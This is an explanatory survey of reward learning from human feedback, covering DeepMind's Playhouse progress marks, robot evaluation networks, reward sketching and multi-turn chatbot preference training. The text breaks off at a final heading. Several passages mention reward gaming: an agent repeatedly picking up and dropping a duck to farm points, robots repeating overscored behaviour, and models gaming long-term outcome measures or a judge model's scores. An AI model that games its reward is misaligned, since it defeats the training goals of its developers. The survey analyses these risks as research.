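*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 2022 study in which the Interactive Agents Team had people mark a single recording from a simulated house. Software turned the marks into comparisons between earlier and later moments. Comparing separate recordings would have meant watching two five-minute videos with little in common, whereas comparing answers to different prompts usually means reading two short texts.

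### The Playhouse

In the simulated house, called the Playhouse, two players control virtual robots for five minutes per episode. Software randomly chooses the rooms, furniture and toys each time. The "setter" writes instructions and questions, and the "solver" carries them out or answers. Setters often started from a general prompt, such as asking the other player to bring them something, and made up the details. Typical requests were "Bring me two tissue rolls" and "Hit the book using another book".

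*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes nearly three years' worth of recorded play between pairs of people that includes more than 778,000 different instructions. Each episode had about four instructions, and each instruction took 39 seconds on average.

Programmers could not easily write a reward for all this. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) points out that even for a request to lift something, they would have to decide how high counts as lifted, which varies with the object.

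The team therefore began by training an agent to imitate human solvers. Without this stage, agents "just move randomly and speak nonsense", which makes it very hard to give them feedback (DeepMind, 2022). The imitation agent succeeded in 75% of its interactions with people in the 2021 tests and became the baseline for the 2022 study.

### Marking one recording

The team next recorded people giving instructions to the imitation agent. In some episodes, a second person watched, took over the controls when the agent was failing, finished the task and handed control back. Raters later viewed these recordings, and others of two people playing together, from the solver's point of view. They could skip backwards and forwards, and clicked wherever they saw progress or a mistake.

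For the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", raters were to give a positive mark when the solver picked up the duck, entered the bedroom or put the duck on the shelf. They were to give a negative mark when it picked up something else, wandered into another room or knocked things over. Raters also marked everything the solver said. If the setter asked for a ball and there were two, it counted as progress when the solver asked which ball the setter meant.

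The raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Marking yielded far more feedback than choosing between two recordings, which would have given one answer for ten minutes of video. But most episodes had only one rater, so the team could rarely check whether raters disagreed about the same event.

A positive mark counts as a preference for the moment after it over the moment before it, and a negative mark counts as the opposite. The team call these judgements "inter-temporal", a term from economics for choices between different times. Both moments come from the same episode and share the room, the objects and the person giving instructions, so the effect of an easy room cancels out, as the prompt offset does.

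However, the rater sees only one attempt at each task, so this is not a matched pair in the usual sense. A positive mark for picking up the duck means that the agent is better off than it was a moment earlier, but it doesn't show whether another route to the duck would have been better.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) offers one way to interpret the marks. In its model, people judge an unfinished piece of behaviour by the reward earned so far plus the value they give to the state it ends in. If raters assumed the agent would always act perfectly from then on, picking up the duck would add nothing, because they would already expect it. A positive mark therefore makes more sense if the rater doubted that the agent would succeed. A rater who gives the agent a 40% chance of success at the start, and 70% once it has the duck, would see picking it up as progress. On this reading,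 the marks depend partly on how capable raters think the agent is, which may change as it improves.

### From marks to rewards

The reward model takes all the images and dialogue in an episode up to a given moment and produces a score, U, which the team call utility. The software trains it as follows:

1. Draw a marked episode from the collection.
2. Take two moments from it, t₁ and a later one t₂, and calculate U for each.
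3. Check which marks lie between them and apply the matching loss from the table below.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, and repeat for the other pairs of moments.

| Marks between the two moments | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) |
| Only negative | −ln σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) |
| None | C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))² |
| Both kinds | Skip the pair |

Here σ is the logistic function. The first two rows are the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, applied to two moments instead of two separate behaviours, so the team call this an inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. The third row penalises changes in the score over unmarked stretches, when nothing notable happens, and C controls the strength of that penalty.

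Suppose the agent picks up the orange duck (positive), carries it into the bedroom (positive) and puts it on the bed instead of the shelf (negative). The network currently gives the start a score of 0, holding the duck 1, reaching the bedroom 2 and leaving the duck on the bed 1.5. The four moments form six pairs:

| Earlier moment | Later moment | Marks between | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Holding the duck | + | 0.31 |
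| Holding the duck | In the bedroom | + | 0.31 |
| Start | In the bedroom | + + | 0.13 |
| In the bedroom | Duck on the bed | − | 0.47 |
| Holding the duck | Duck on the bed | + − | Skipped |
| Start | Duck on the bed | + + − | Skipped |

The negative mark has the largest loss because the score fell by only half a point, so training pushes hardest for a bigger fall there. If the agent also stood still holding the duck and its score drifted from 1 to 1.2, the penalty with C set to 1 would be 0.04, and training would push the drift toward zero.

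Once the reward model is ready, the agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

where x_t stands for everything seen and said up to step t. In the example, the agent earns 1, then 1, then −0.5, for a total of 1.5, which is the final utility minus the initial one. Each episode has its own offset, as each prompt does in same-prompt comparisons, so the scores can't show whether one episode went better than another.

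Using the change in utility also removes an obvious way to cheat. If the agent got a point for every positive mark, it could gain points indefinitely by repeatedly picking up the duck and dropping it. When the reward is the change in utility instead, dropping the duck subtracts about as much as picking it up added, provided the network has learned to score both events correctly.

The size of each reward depends on how consistently raters mark an event, which may not match how much the event matters. For example, suppose that C is 1, that only the moments just before and after an event are considered, and that no rater marks the event as a mistake. If raters mark it as progress 90% of the time and otherwise leave it unmarked, the loss is lowest when utility rises by 1.1 points. If they mark it only half the time, the loss is lowest when utility rises by 0.2 points. The agent could therefore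 earn very little for a step that raters easily miss, even if the task is impossible without it.

The team also created artificial mistakes for about a third of the episodes by replacing the setter's instruction, or the solver's words, with text from another episode. They tried a different reward model that predicted the marks directly, and used its predictions as rewards. This model improved on imitation but did significantly worse than the inter-temporal model, so converting the marks into comparisons seems to have helped.

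### Practising with a recorded person

The team used setter replay, a technique from their earlier *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), to let the agent practise without a person present. Software draws a recorded episode, restores the Playhouse to its exact starting state, and replays the human setter's words and movements step by step. The agent plays the solver and acts freely, while the reward model scores it. The team also kept training the agent on recordings of human solvers during this practice.

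Setter replay depends on resetting the simulator to the original episode's starting room, which raters no longer needed. In each practice episode, the agent makes a new attempt at the recorded instructions from that room. The team could have shown raters the old and new attempts side by side, though the two might soon have had little in common. The simulator could repeat the start of an episode, but it could not provide a person to respond to what the agent did next.

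The recorded setter cannot reply when the agent talks, for example to ask which ball the setter wants. The setter also timed each new instruction to suit the original solver, so a slower agent may receive the next request before finishing the previous one.

The team tried replacing the recording with a second agent that had learned to imitate human setters. Solvers trained this way did as well as the others in live sessions with people and on easier test scenarios, but worse on the hard ones. A learned setter can react to the solver, but it has to produce requests that are sensible, possible and varied enough to teach the solver something.

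### Tests with identical openings

Testing raised a similar problem. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that in live sessions, people tend to give somewhat easier instructions to less capable agents, so a weak agent's success rate can overstate its ability.

The team responded with the Standardised Test Suite, which gives every agent the same starting situations. Software replays part of a recorded episode and forces the agent to repeat the original solver's actions. At a chosen moment, often just after an instruction, the agent takes over. People then watch the agent's behaviour and mark it as a success or a failure. This took less than a sixth as much human time as live testing. It also ranked agents in much the same order as live testing, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for automatically scored tests.

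The 2022 study used 162 scenarios chosen from episodes in which people had deliberately tried to challenge the agent. Each agent attempted every scenario 10 times, producing 1,620 recordings per agent. The agent trained on human feedback succeeded significantly more often than the imitation agent and took less time. It also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. Another agent, trained with programmed rewards for six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly on the 162 scenarios.

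In live sessions, the agent trained on feedback succeeded 89% of the time. The Interactive Agents Team report this as 93% of the human rate in one place and 92% in another, which implies that people in the same role succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. If setters gave the better agent harder requests, the live results would understate its improvement over imitation. The shared openings avoid this problem, so they are stronger evidence that the training worked.

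The team did not train a second agent on ordinary paired comparisons between two episodes, so these results do not show whether such an agent would have performed worse, or by how much.

The team also tested whether another round of feedback would improve the agent further, this time using only requests to build towers. They collected and marked 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a new agent. They then collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent, added the new marks to the old ones and repeated the process. Each round produced a better tower builder, and the second agent scored higher than the human players, though their score does not reflect expert performance. On an earlier version of the scenario test, the average human player scored about 73%, partly because of clumsy controls and strict or mistaken raters, while skilled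 players scored close to 100%.

Labelling no longer required the simulator to restore an earlier state, but setter replay, used in training, and the scenario test still did. The scenario test needs an exact copy of that state, and building the software to save and restore the Playhouse took considerable engineering work. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* calls this "likely to be intractable" outside simulators. In a real kitchen, people could still mark recordings of a robot, but its developers would need other ways to train and test it.

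### Short-sighted judgements

The team's main worry about the method itself is that raters may focus on what they can easily see at the time. An action that looks like a mistake may be necessary later, and an agent that has learned to avoid it will never reach the goal.

Suppose someone asks the agent to put the duck in a box that is already full. The agent has to take out a ball first, but the raters' instructions list picking up the wrong object as a mistake. Suppose also that taking out the ball lowers utility by 0.5, and putting the duck in the box 50 steps later raises it by 2. The total is positive, so the agent ought to accept the early loss. However, the team's training settings reduce the weight of future rewards by 4% per step. When the agent decides whether to touch the ball, the 2 points are worth only 0.26, which is less than the 0.5 it would lose, so in this example it leaves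 the ball in the box.

Less discounting would help in this example, but it would not correct a rater who had misunderstood the plan. The team suggest collecting judgements of longer interactions, although these would provide less frequent feedback. Raters would also have to weigh several minutes of behaviour at once, which would bring back some of the difficulty that marks were supposed to avoid.

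Feedback also improved question answering less than it improved movement and object handling. One likely reason is that a short answer such as "yes" has few intermediate steps for raters to mark, whereas fetching a duck gives them several chances to reward progress. Setter replay also gave the agent no practice at real back-and-forth conversation.

### What later researchers kept

Researchers do not appear to have widely adopted the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model under that name, but the idea of rewarding progress has lasted. For example, *World Potential Model* (2026) gives less credit to an agent that loses progress toward a goal.

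*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) describes another way to get a comparison from one recording. A person watches a robot movement and says how to improve it, such as by staying farther from the stove. Software represents the movement as a list of numbers, shifts those numbers in the direction of the correction, and treats the result as the preferred version. The two versions differ only in what the person asked to change, so they work like a matched pair, and the robot doesn't have to move again.

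In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) used recordings from the same simulated household, but had raters record whether the agent completed a task and, if so, when, instead of using progress marks. They then trained a model that processes images and text to answer questions such as whether the agent had placed a cactus to the left of the sofa. They argue that people sometimes find it easier to label success directly than to state a preference.

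Their model's accuracy was 83.4% on new episodes of familiar tasks, compared with about 88% for people. These figures give successes and failures equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's accuracy fell to 59.3%, while a detector built specifically for the Playhouse scored 49.9%. Labelling success avoids the need for two comparable recordings, but a reward model still has to recognise success in tasks it has never seen.

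DeepMind later moved on to SIMA, an agent that plays many different video games, which *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced. The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a successor that still trains in the Playhouse as well as in commercial games. Each of its reinforcement learning tasks has a saved starting state, a written instruction and a program that checks for success, so training still depends on resets.

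The SIMA Team also brought back direct comparisons, asking people to watch two attempts at the same instruction and choose the more successful one. They used these choices to evaluate agents and calibrate reward models. Most of the recordings came from short tasks with a predefined start, which are much easier to compare than two whole Playhouse episodes.

For a game that SIMA 2 had not trained on, the team used Google's Gemini model to score each video from 0 to 100. They adjusted its scoring instructions so that its scores agreed with a small set of human preferences. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent's scores rose over successive rounds of training and passed 50, the threshold for success. But Gemini supplied both the training scores and the measure of improvement, so the agent may partly have learned what Gemini scores highly. In another version, Gemini also set new tasks while the agent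 played and could change them in response to what the agent did, which a recorded setter cannot do.

Other researchers have kept fully matched pairs where they can control the surroundings. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare clips with the same starting point, goal and obstacles.

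## Physical robots and traffic

Someone has to put everything back before a physical robot can have the same start twice. In the tests described in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019), the robot arm returned to its starting position automatically, but a person had to place the blocks in each of ten starting arrangements for every policy. Physical robots also wear out and cannot be run faster than real time. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) adds that lighting is hard to reproduce and that robots of the same model differ slightly. Traffic is even harder to reproduce, because a car can go back to a junction but the other drivers will not repeat what they did.

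### Two policies in one scene

RoboArena is a network of evaluators at seven universities who accept this cost in order to compare general-purpose robot policies. They all use the same kind of robot arm, mounted on a movable table. A comparison has five steps:

1. A central server picks two policies at random and doesn't tell the evaluator which they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
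3. The first policy runs until it finishes the task or runs out of time.
4. The evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible, and the second policy runs.
5. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better, and explains why in writing.

The setup only has to match within each pair. The next comparison can use a different room, objects and task, so the universities don't have to build identical scenes.

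The evaluators made 612 comparisons of seven policies. Christiano and colleagues used a similar number, 700, to teach a simulated robot a single task, and each comparison took a person a few seconds. With real robots, each comparison required two runs and a reset.

Reusing recordings can reduce the work of producing matched pairs. For one study in Bıyık (2022), *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, researchers filmed a real robot making 351 movements that put a banana on one of three shelves, and people then ranked the videos online, six at a time. If every movement starts from the same arrangement, the 351 recordings contain 61,425 matched pairs. But they cover only those movements, so a robot that keeps learning would need new recordings.

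To check the RoboArena ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the task after each comparison, for 4,284 runs in total. The average progress scores from all these runs gave a reference ranking. The ranking from pairwise comparisons came much closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking came from the same evaluators and tasks, whereas the conventional test used its own tasks.

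Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. NVIDIA's annotators also had clear preferences between chatbot answers with equal marks.

A shared scene makes a comparison fair, but it does not make every comparison equally informative. Atreya and colleagues found that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked the policies less accurately than a version that allows for different kinds of task:

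$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_t \nu_t\, \sigma(a_t - \tau_t)\,[1 - \sigma(b_t - \tau_t)]$$

Here σ is the logistic curve, ν_t is the share of tasks of type t, τ_t is their difficulty, and a_t and b_t are the two policies' abilities on them. Each term can be read as the chance that A manages the task and B does not. If A's ability is 1 and B's is 0, then at a difficulty of 0.5, A alone succeeds 39% of the time and B alone 14%. At a difficulty of 4, these figures fall to 5% and 2%, because both policies nearly always fail. At both difficulties, A wins 73% of the cases where only one policy succeeds, but such cases are about eight times rarer on the harder task. The simulated bicycle had the same problem when it started from positions where every policy fell over.

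RoboArena ranks policies and does not train a reward model. Collecting matched pairs this way for training would take much more work, because the robot's behaviour changes as it learns, so people would have to keep judging it.

### A curve drawn over one recording

Cabi and colleagues had people label one robot attempt at a time instead of comparing pairs of runs. In their method, reward sketching, a person moves through a video of the attempt and draws a curve showing how close the robot is to finishing the task. A zone at the top of the curve means success. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute.

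Annotators largely agreed about which moments in a video were better, but often used the scale differently. The researchers therefore trained the reward model mainly on the order of frames within each video. If the sketch puts frame q more than 0.2 above frame p, the loss is

$$L = \max\{0,\; r(p) - r(q) + 0.1\}$$

Suppose the sketch rises from 0.1 at the start to 0.5 when the robot grips the block, and the network scores these two frames 0.25 and 0.30. The loss is 0.05, and it falls to zero once the network's scores are at least 0.1 apart. The loss would be the same if the annotator had drawn a rise of 0.8 instead of 0.4.

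Like the progress marks in DeepMind's simulated house, these comparisons stay within one recording, so they don't use matched pairs of attempts. Sketching also provides a fixed reference point, which the marks lacked. A second loss pushes frames in the success zone above 0.9 and all other frames below 0.7, which puts different recordings on roughly the same scale.

The researchers sketched 894 episodes for lifting a green block and 1,201 for stacking it on a red one. The reward model then scored about 37,900 stored episodes, many of them recorded for other tasks, and the robot learned from the scored recordings without further practice. With familiar objects, it lifted the block in 80% of tests and stacked it in 60%. With green objects it had never seen, the rates were 50% and 40%. When the robot learned only from recordings of the task itself, it almost always failed.

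Early reward models also gave high scores to behaviour nobody wanted. People fixed this by sketching the episodes where it happened and training again, usually two or three times per task. In a separate experiment, a person kept adding sketches while a robot learned to insert a USB key. The robot's success rate passed 80% within 8 hours, with 100 sketched demonstrations and about 65 further sketches.

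Cabi and colleagues say sketching suits tasks where people can reliably compare two moments. It would be hard to use for walking, which repeats the same movements, or for tasks where speed matters. Comparing two whole attempts may be easier in such cases.

### Comparing recordings that nobody matched

Reward sketching needs a person to draw new curves for every task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained one reward model for many tasks, using more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. For successful attempts, software assumes that progress rises evenly, so a frame halfway through counts as 50% done. This makes no sense for a robot that nearly finishes and then drops the object, so Robometer learns from failures through comparisons. Software builds the pairs and works out the answers from what it already knows about the recordings:

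| Pair | Preferred recording | Same start? |
|---|---|---|
| Two attempts at the same instruction | The success, or the one with more progress | Not necessarily |
| Recordings of two different tasks, with one instruction | The one that follows the instruction | No |
| A successful recording and a copy that rewinds partway through | The original | Yes |

(Another version of the third pair plays the whole stretch backwards, so it starts where the original ends.) The rewound copy gives a perfectly matched start without anyone touching a robot. But a rewound lift looks like a robot carefully putting an object back, and most robots probably don't fail that way.

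The network reads both recordings and predicts directly which is better, without the Bradley-Terry formula. The rewards for training robots come from a separate progress estimate, which the comparisons affect only through the parts of the network that both tasks share. Any offset between recordings therefore does not have to cancel.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested versions of the model on new recordings from six scenes that were not in its training data:

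| Training | Scores rise over time in successful attempts | Attempts ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Both measures run from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, a ranking score of 0.31 means the model orders 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82%. Most of the improvement came before the model saw any failed attempts, so even pairs from different tasks or artificially rewound videos seem useful. These tests did not include a version trained on real attempts with matched starts, which might have done better still.

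Robometer's rewards also improved an existing policy on a real robot. After up to 45 minutes of practice, the policy's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85%. With rewards from RoboReward, an earlier model that grades recordings from 1 to 5, it rose to 55%. RoboReward often gave top marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. Each figure comes from 20 tests, so the difference between the two reward models is six successes.

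Robometer's output also determined when each attempt counted as a success. People still had to reset the scene between attempts, but they did not have to recreate an earlier scene exactly so that a judge could compare two attempts.

RoboArena's data found a second use here. Robometer's training set includes its progress scores, and RoboReward also learned partly from its recordings.

### Labels for success and failure

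Success labels, like those that Du and colleagues collected in the simulated house, also don't require comparing pairs of attempts, but the robot learns nothing from them about how close a failed attempt came to success. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared success labels with Robometer's progress rewards on two simulated tasks. Success labels alone eventually brought the robot close to 100% success, but it learned two to four times as efficiently with the progress rewards.

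They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks from a mixture of good and poor demonstrations. With Robometer's rewards, the arm succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as with the best alternative for each task. RoboReward's grades worked about as well as success labels, partly because poor attempts often got high grades.

Some recordings have no clear outcome. *Event2Reward* (2026) keeps these if they still show which moments are further along than others. A recording that can't be given a success label may still provide comparisons between its own moments.

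Progress scores can rise simply because time has passed. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that any score that rises steadily will agree with the order of frames in a successful video. This explains how the progress-only version of Robometer could score 0.93 on the first measure and still rank attempts badly.

They tested 27 reward models and similar evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, including cases where:

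- the robot moves but has no effect on the object;
- it puts the object in the wrong place;
- it achieves the goal and then undoes it;
- the camera cannot see whether it succeeded.

The best models' final scores were good enough for choosing between whole attempts or filtering out bad ones. But their moment-by-moment scores tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting when a robot had undone its progress. No model indicated that the crucial view was missing.

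This matters most when a robot trains on the scores. A model that only has to pick the better of two finished attempts can score both too high and still choose correctly. A robot in training will find behaviour that scores too high and repeat it. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite work in which training against a fixed learned reward made robots succeed more often but also go for the wrong object more often.

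### Drivers whose preferences change

Traffic is easy to repeat in a simulator. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), each question shows two ways for the user's car to drive from the same position. A second car follows the same fixed path in both, which keeps the pair matched. But the second car never reacts to the user's car, whereas a real driver might brake if the user's car pulled out.

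A question about what to do next can also provide a matched pair. In an example from *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the software asks whether the driver would rather slow down or overtake, and both options start from the car's current position. In a simulated driving study, this method needed fewer questions than either of the two methods it was compared with and produced driving that followed people's preferences better. However, the person has to judge at least one option that the car will never carry out.

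A driver's preference may change even when the cars are in identical positions on the road. Bıyık gives the example of a driver whose car slows down when another car cuts in. The driver gets frustrated and, the next time this happens, would rather block the other car. If software learns one fixed reward from both preferences, the change looks like a mistake or random noise.

He therefore used hierarchical queries, which link several choices together:

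1. The person watches a short opening clip, such as another car cutting in, and doesn't choose anything.
2. They choose between two continuations, both of which start where the opening clip ended.
3. They choose between two more continuations, which start where their preferred clip ended.

The two options at each step have the same position on the road and the same history, so they form a matched pair. The second choice can also show whether the events of the first choice changed what the person wants.

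The model assumes that a driver is always in one of a few moods, each with its own reward function. After each clip, the chance of moving from mood m to mood n is

$$P(m \to n) \propto G(m,n)\, e^{u(n)}$$

where G(m,n) is how readily people move between the two moods in general, and u(n) is how useful mood n would have been in the clip they just saw. Suppose a calm driver has just been cut off, and impatience would have been more useful by 1 point. If G is the same for both moods, there is a 73% chance that the driver becomes impatient. If calm drivers normally stay calm 80% of the time, the chance is only 40%.

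Suppose that calm drivers let another car in 88% of the time and impatient drivers 12% of the time. A driver with a 27% chance of being impatient will let the car in 68% of the time. If that chance rises to 73%, the driver will let it in 32% of the time. The driver's more likely choice has changed, even though the road looks the same and the two options haven't changed. When a person's preferences depend on recent events, a matched context has to include those events.

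Bıyık tested the method on a database of 10,000 randomly generated driving questions. With simulated users who had two moods, the software learned the reward function for each mood, even when the users made mistakes. It took longer to learn what made the users switch moods. Choosing informative questions instead of random ones sped up learning for one of the two moods.

Ten people then took part in a study. They differed widely in how much they cared about staying in the middle of the lane and away from the edge of the road, but had very similar preferences about speed and avoiding collisions. The software did not find significantly different reward functions for the two moods in individual people, so the learned rewards are little evidence that these people changed their preferences within a question. However, they were watching a simulation and may not have felt the frustration a real driver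 would.

### Predicting both outcomes

A network that predicts the results of a robot's actions, like the one Liu and colleagues trained in simulation, could make matched pairs without a physical reset. In a real kitchen, the software could predict two possible futures from the current camera image and show them to a person before the robot moves.

The person would then be judging predictions. If the network wrongly predicts that a cup will stay upright, the person may choose the movement that would knock it over. Starting both predictions from the same image does not prevent this error. Atreya and colleagues warn that even simulators built for realism sometimes fail to show how well policies work in the real world and often support only a narrow range of tasks.

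Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report one encouraging experiment with this general approach. They combined Robometer with DreamZero, a system that predicts the results of its actions, and raised DreamZero's success rate from 20% to 70%. Robometer made the judgements, so the experiment did not test whether people can reliably compare predicted futures. Predicting traffic would be harder still, because the network would also have to predict how each driver would respond to a manoeuvre that never happens.

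## Long conversations and tool-using agents

A chatbot user's behaviour is hard to reproduce, so two conversations can open with the same message and have little in common a few turns later. Suppose someone asks for help planning a week in Portugal. One reply proposes a route, and the person starts arguing about hotel prices, while another asks about the budget, and the person mentions a toddler. By the fifth turn, one conversation is about hotels and the other is about pushchairs, so the fifth reply in each has no counterpart in the other.

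Two attempts at a task by an agent that uses tools, such as a program that edits code or books appointments, diverge when the agent makes different changes in each. If it renames a file at step 3 in only one attempt, every later command runs on different files. If two attempts have an 80% chance at each step of staying in the same situation, the chance that they are still in the same situation is 33% after five steps and 11% after ten.

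The agent causes part of this divergence, and a judge should count that part. The chatbot that asked about the budget deserves some credit for finding out about the toddler. The rest is luck, such as a user being in a hurry. Because both attempts start from the same point, a judge can fairly compare them as wholes, but that comparison doesn't show which reply or action made the difference.

### Choosing one reply at a time

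Anthropic kept its pairs matched by asking for a choice at every turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* describes the method, and its full title is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Paid workers chatted with a model, and each time the model's turn came they saw two possible replies. They picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. (In conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one.)

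The two replies in each pair follow exactly the same conversation, so they stay matched however long the conversation gets. A conversation with ten model turns gives ten matched pairs, and nobody has to repeat any part of it.

The drawback is that nobody finds out where the rejected reply would have led. A question about the budget may look less helpful than a complete itinerary, even if it would have led to a better holiday. The conversations also differ from those the model would have on its own, because a person removes one of two replies at every turn. When workers choose the more helpful reply, the data will contain fewer examples of the model getting confused after a run of poor replies.

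### Comparing whole conversations

Some faults appear only over several turns. For example, a reply can be good on its own but repeat what the chatbot has already said twice. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, therefore showed judges two complete conversations side by side, each between a chatbot and a person. Judges had to ignore the people's lines, which were in grey, and choose between the chatbots. The pairs were unmatched, since the two people could be different and say quite different things.

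The wording of the question strongly affected how often people agreed. About 20 people answered each version for the same pair of conversations. When asked which speaker was interesting if one had to be interesting and the other boring, 86.7% gave the same answer, but only 69.6% did when asked which speaker was more boring. Li and colleagues had deliberately picked an easy pair, comparing a person with a weak, repetitive chatbot, so these rates don't show that whole conversations are easier to judge than single answers, on which InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time.

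Li and colleagues also had judges compare pairs of conversations in which both were with the same chatbot. Judges split close to 50/50 on all three qualities tested, which suggests that differences between the human partners average out over many pairs. But this makes comparisons between different chatbots fair only if each chatbot talked to a similar mix of people. The conversations came from separate earlier studies. If one study had recruited livelier partners, its chatbots might have seemed more interesting, and comparing a chatbot with itself would not reveal this.

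Comparing whole conversations takes a lot of human time, because one person has to hold each conversation before another can judge it. Having the chatbot play both sides reduces that time. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes using these self-chats to settle some design choices and saving conversations with people for the final evaluation.

### Which method detects more

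Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried both methods on the same chatbots. They compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three variants. One had no minimum reply length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one had learned from Reddit posts without further training on dialogue. In each conversation, the person and the chatbot took six turns each. The table shows how often people preferred the full BlenderBot, which the researchers expected to be better:

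| How the variant differed | Choosing reply by reply | Comparing whole conversations | Marking one conversation from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 58% |
| Fewer parameters | 49% | 56% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 71% |

The reply-by-reply method was much better at identifying the chatbot without dialogue training. Smith and colleagues suggest that nonsensical replies are obvious during a conversation but easier to miss when reading it afterwards. Differences in length, however, stand out when two conversations are side by side. The two methods took similar amounts of workers' time, averaging 5.7 hours for each reply-by-reply comparison and 6.0 hours for each whole-conversation comparison.

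The 93% is based on which chatbot won most of the last five turns. On single turns, the figure was 82%. Five independent votes that are each right 82% of the time produce a correct majority 96% of the time, so pooling votes can explain the whole increase from 82% to 93%. Even the single-turn figure is well above 70%. An earlier test had found no significant difference between the two chatbots in the second row, so the 49% there may not be a failure.

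Judges of whole conversations may also give too much weight to the end. When workers rated each reply and then the whole conversation, their ratings of later replies tended to predict the overall rating better than their ratings of earlier ones. So a chatbot that recovers after a bad start could beat one that was good until its last two replies. These chats had only six turns a side, which is too short to show how much worse the problem gets after an hour.

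### Training on whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) trained models on comparisons of whole conversations that shared only their opening context. They argue that judging replies separately can be misleading because a reply's quality depends on what follows. For example, a seller may get a better deal by first asking a price that seems too high when judged alone.

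A single verdict on a whole conversation has to produce a separate lesson for each reply. Write W(x) for the chance that a conversation now at point x will end up preferred to a fresh conversation with the same opening, and W(x, y) for that chance after the agent gives reply y. The credit for the reply is

$$A(x,y) = W(x,y) - W(x)$$

Suppose a teaching chatbot's lesson currently has a 50% chance of winning, and asking how the student likes to learn raises it to 60%. The question then receives a credit of 0.1. A network learns to estimate these chances from many conversations. The two conversations being compared do not have to match turn by turn, because each reply is compared with everything that might have followed from the opening. The full method also penalises drifting away from a reference model.

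The researchers tested this on simulated lessons, with one language model as the teacher and another as the student. Google's Gemini Ultra, standing in for human judges, chose the better lesson. They compared the method with two ways of training on pairs of replies to the same conversation so far:

- The judge chose between the replies by guessing their effect on the rest of the lesson.
- Software continued the lesson from each reply to the end, and the judge compared the finished lessons.

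Teachers trained on whole lessons did better than both. Gemini Ultra preferred the best whole-lesson method to the guessing method 95% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter model and 72% of the time with a 770-million-parameter model. Part of that lead came from a different training algorithm, which did not use the Bradley-Terry model. When each kind of feedback was used with the usual reward model, the whole-lesson version won 82% of the time with the larger model and 55% with the smaller one.

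More surprisingly, playing out both replies to the end was no better than guessing. A teacher trained that way won 48.5% of its comparisons with the guessing version, according to a smaller AI judge. Lang and colleagues suggest that the results of played-out conversations go out of date as the teacher changes during training. A reply that worked badly with the old teacher may work well with the new one. Pairs that share all their history also can't show whether a completely different lesson would have been better.

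In a second task, a simulated car dealer tried to get the highest price. Training on preferences alone gave an average score of 57.1, close to the 58.4 from training on the price. Training only on which sale went better therefore loses little, at least when the preferences follow the price.

No people were involved. One AI judged the lessons, another played the student, and the lessons lasted about ten turns. A real student might get bored, change the subject or leave.

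*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) lists two later methods, REFUEL and SWEET-RL, that extend training on preferences or predicted outcomes to several turns. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* that training directly on long-term outcomes often fails or teaches a model to game the measure. They trained a network to predict several kinds of user behaviour over different lengths of time, then turned its predictions into preferences between replies. In a live trial, the resulting chatbot kept more users over the long term, although people can return to a chatbot for reasons other than being helped.

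### Two attempts at the same task

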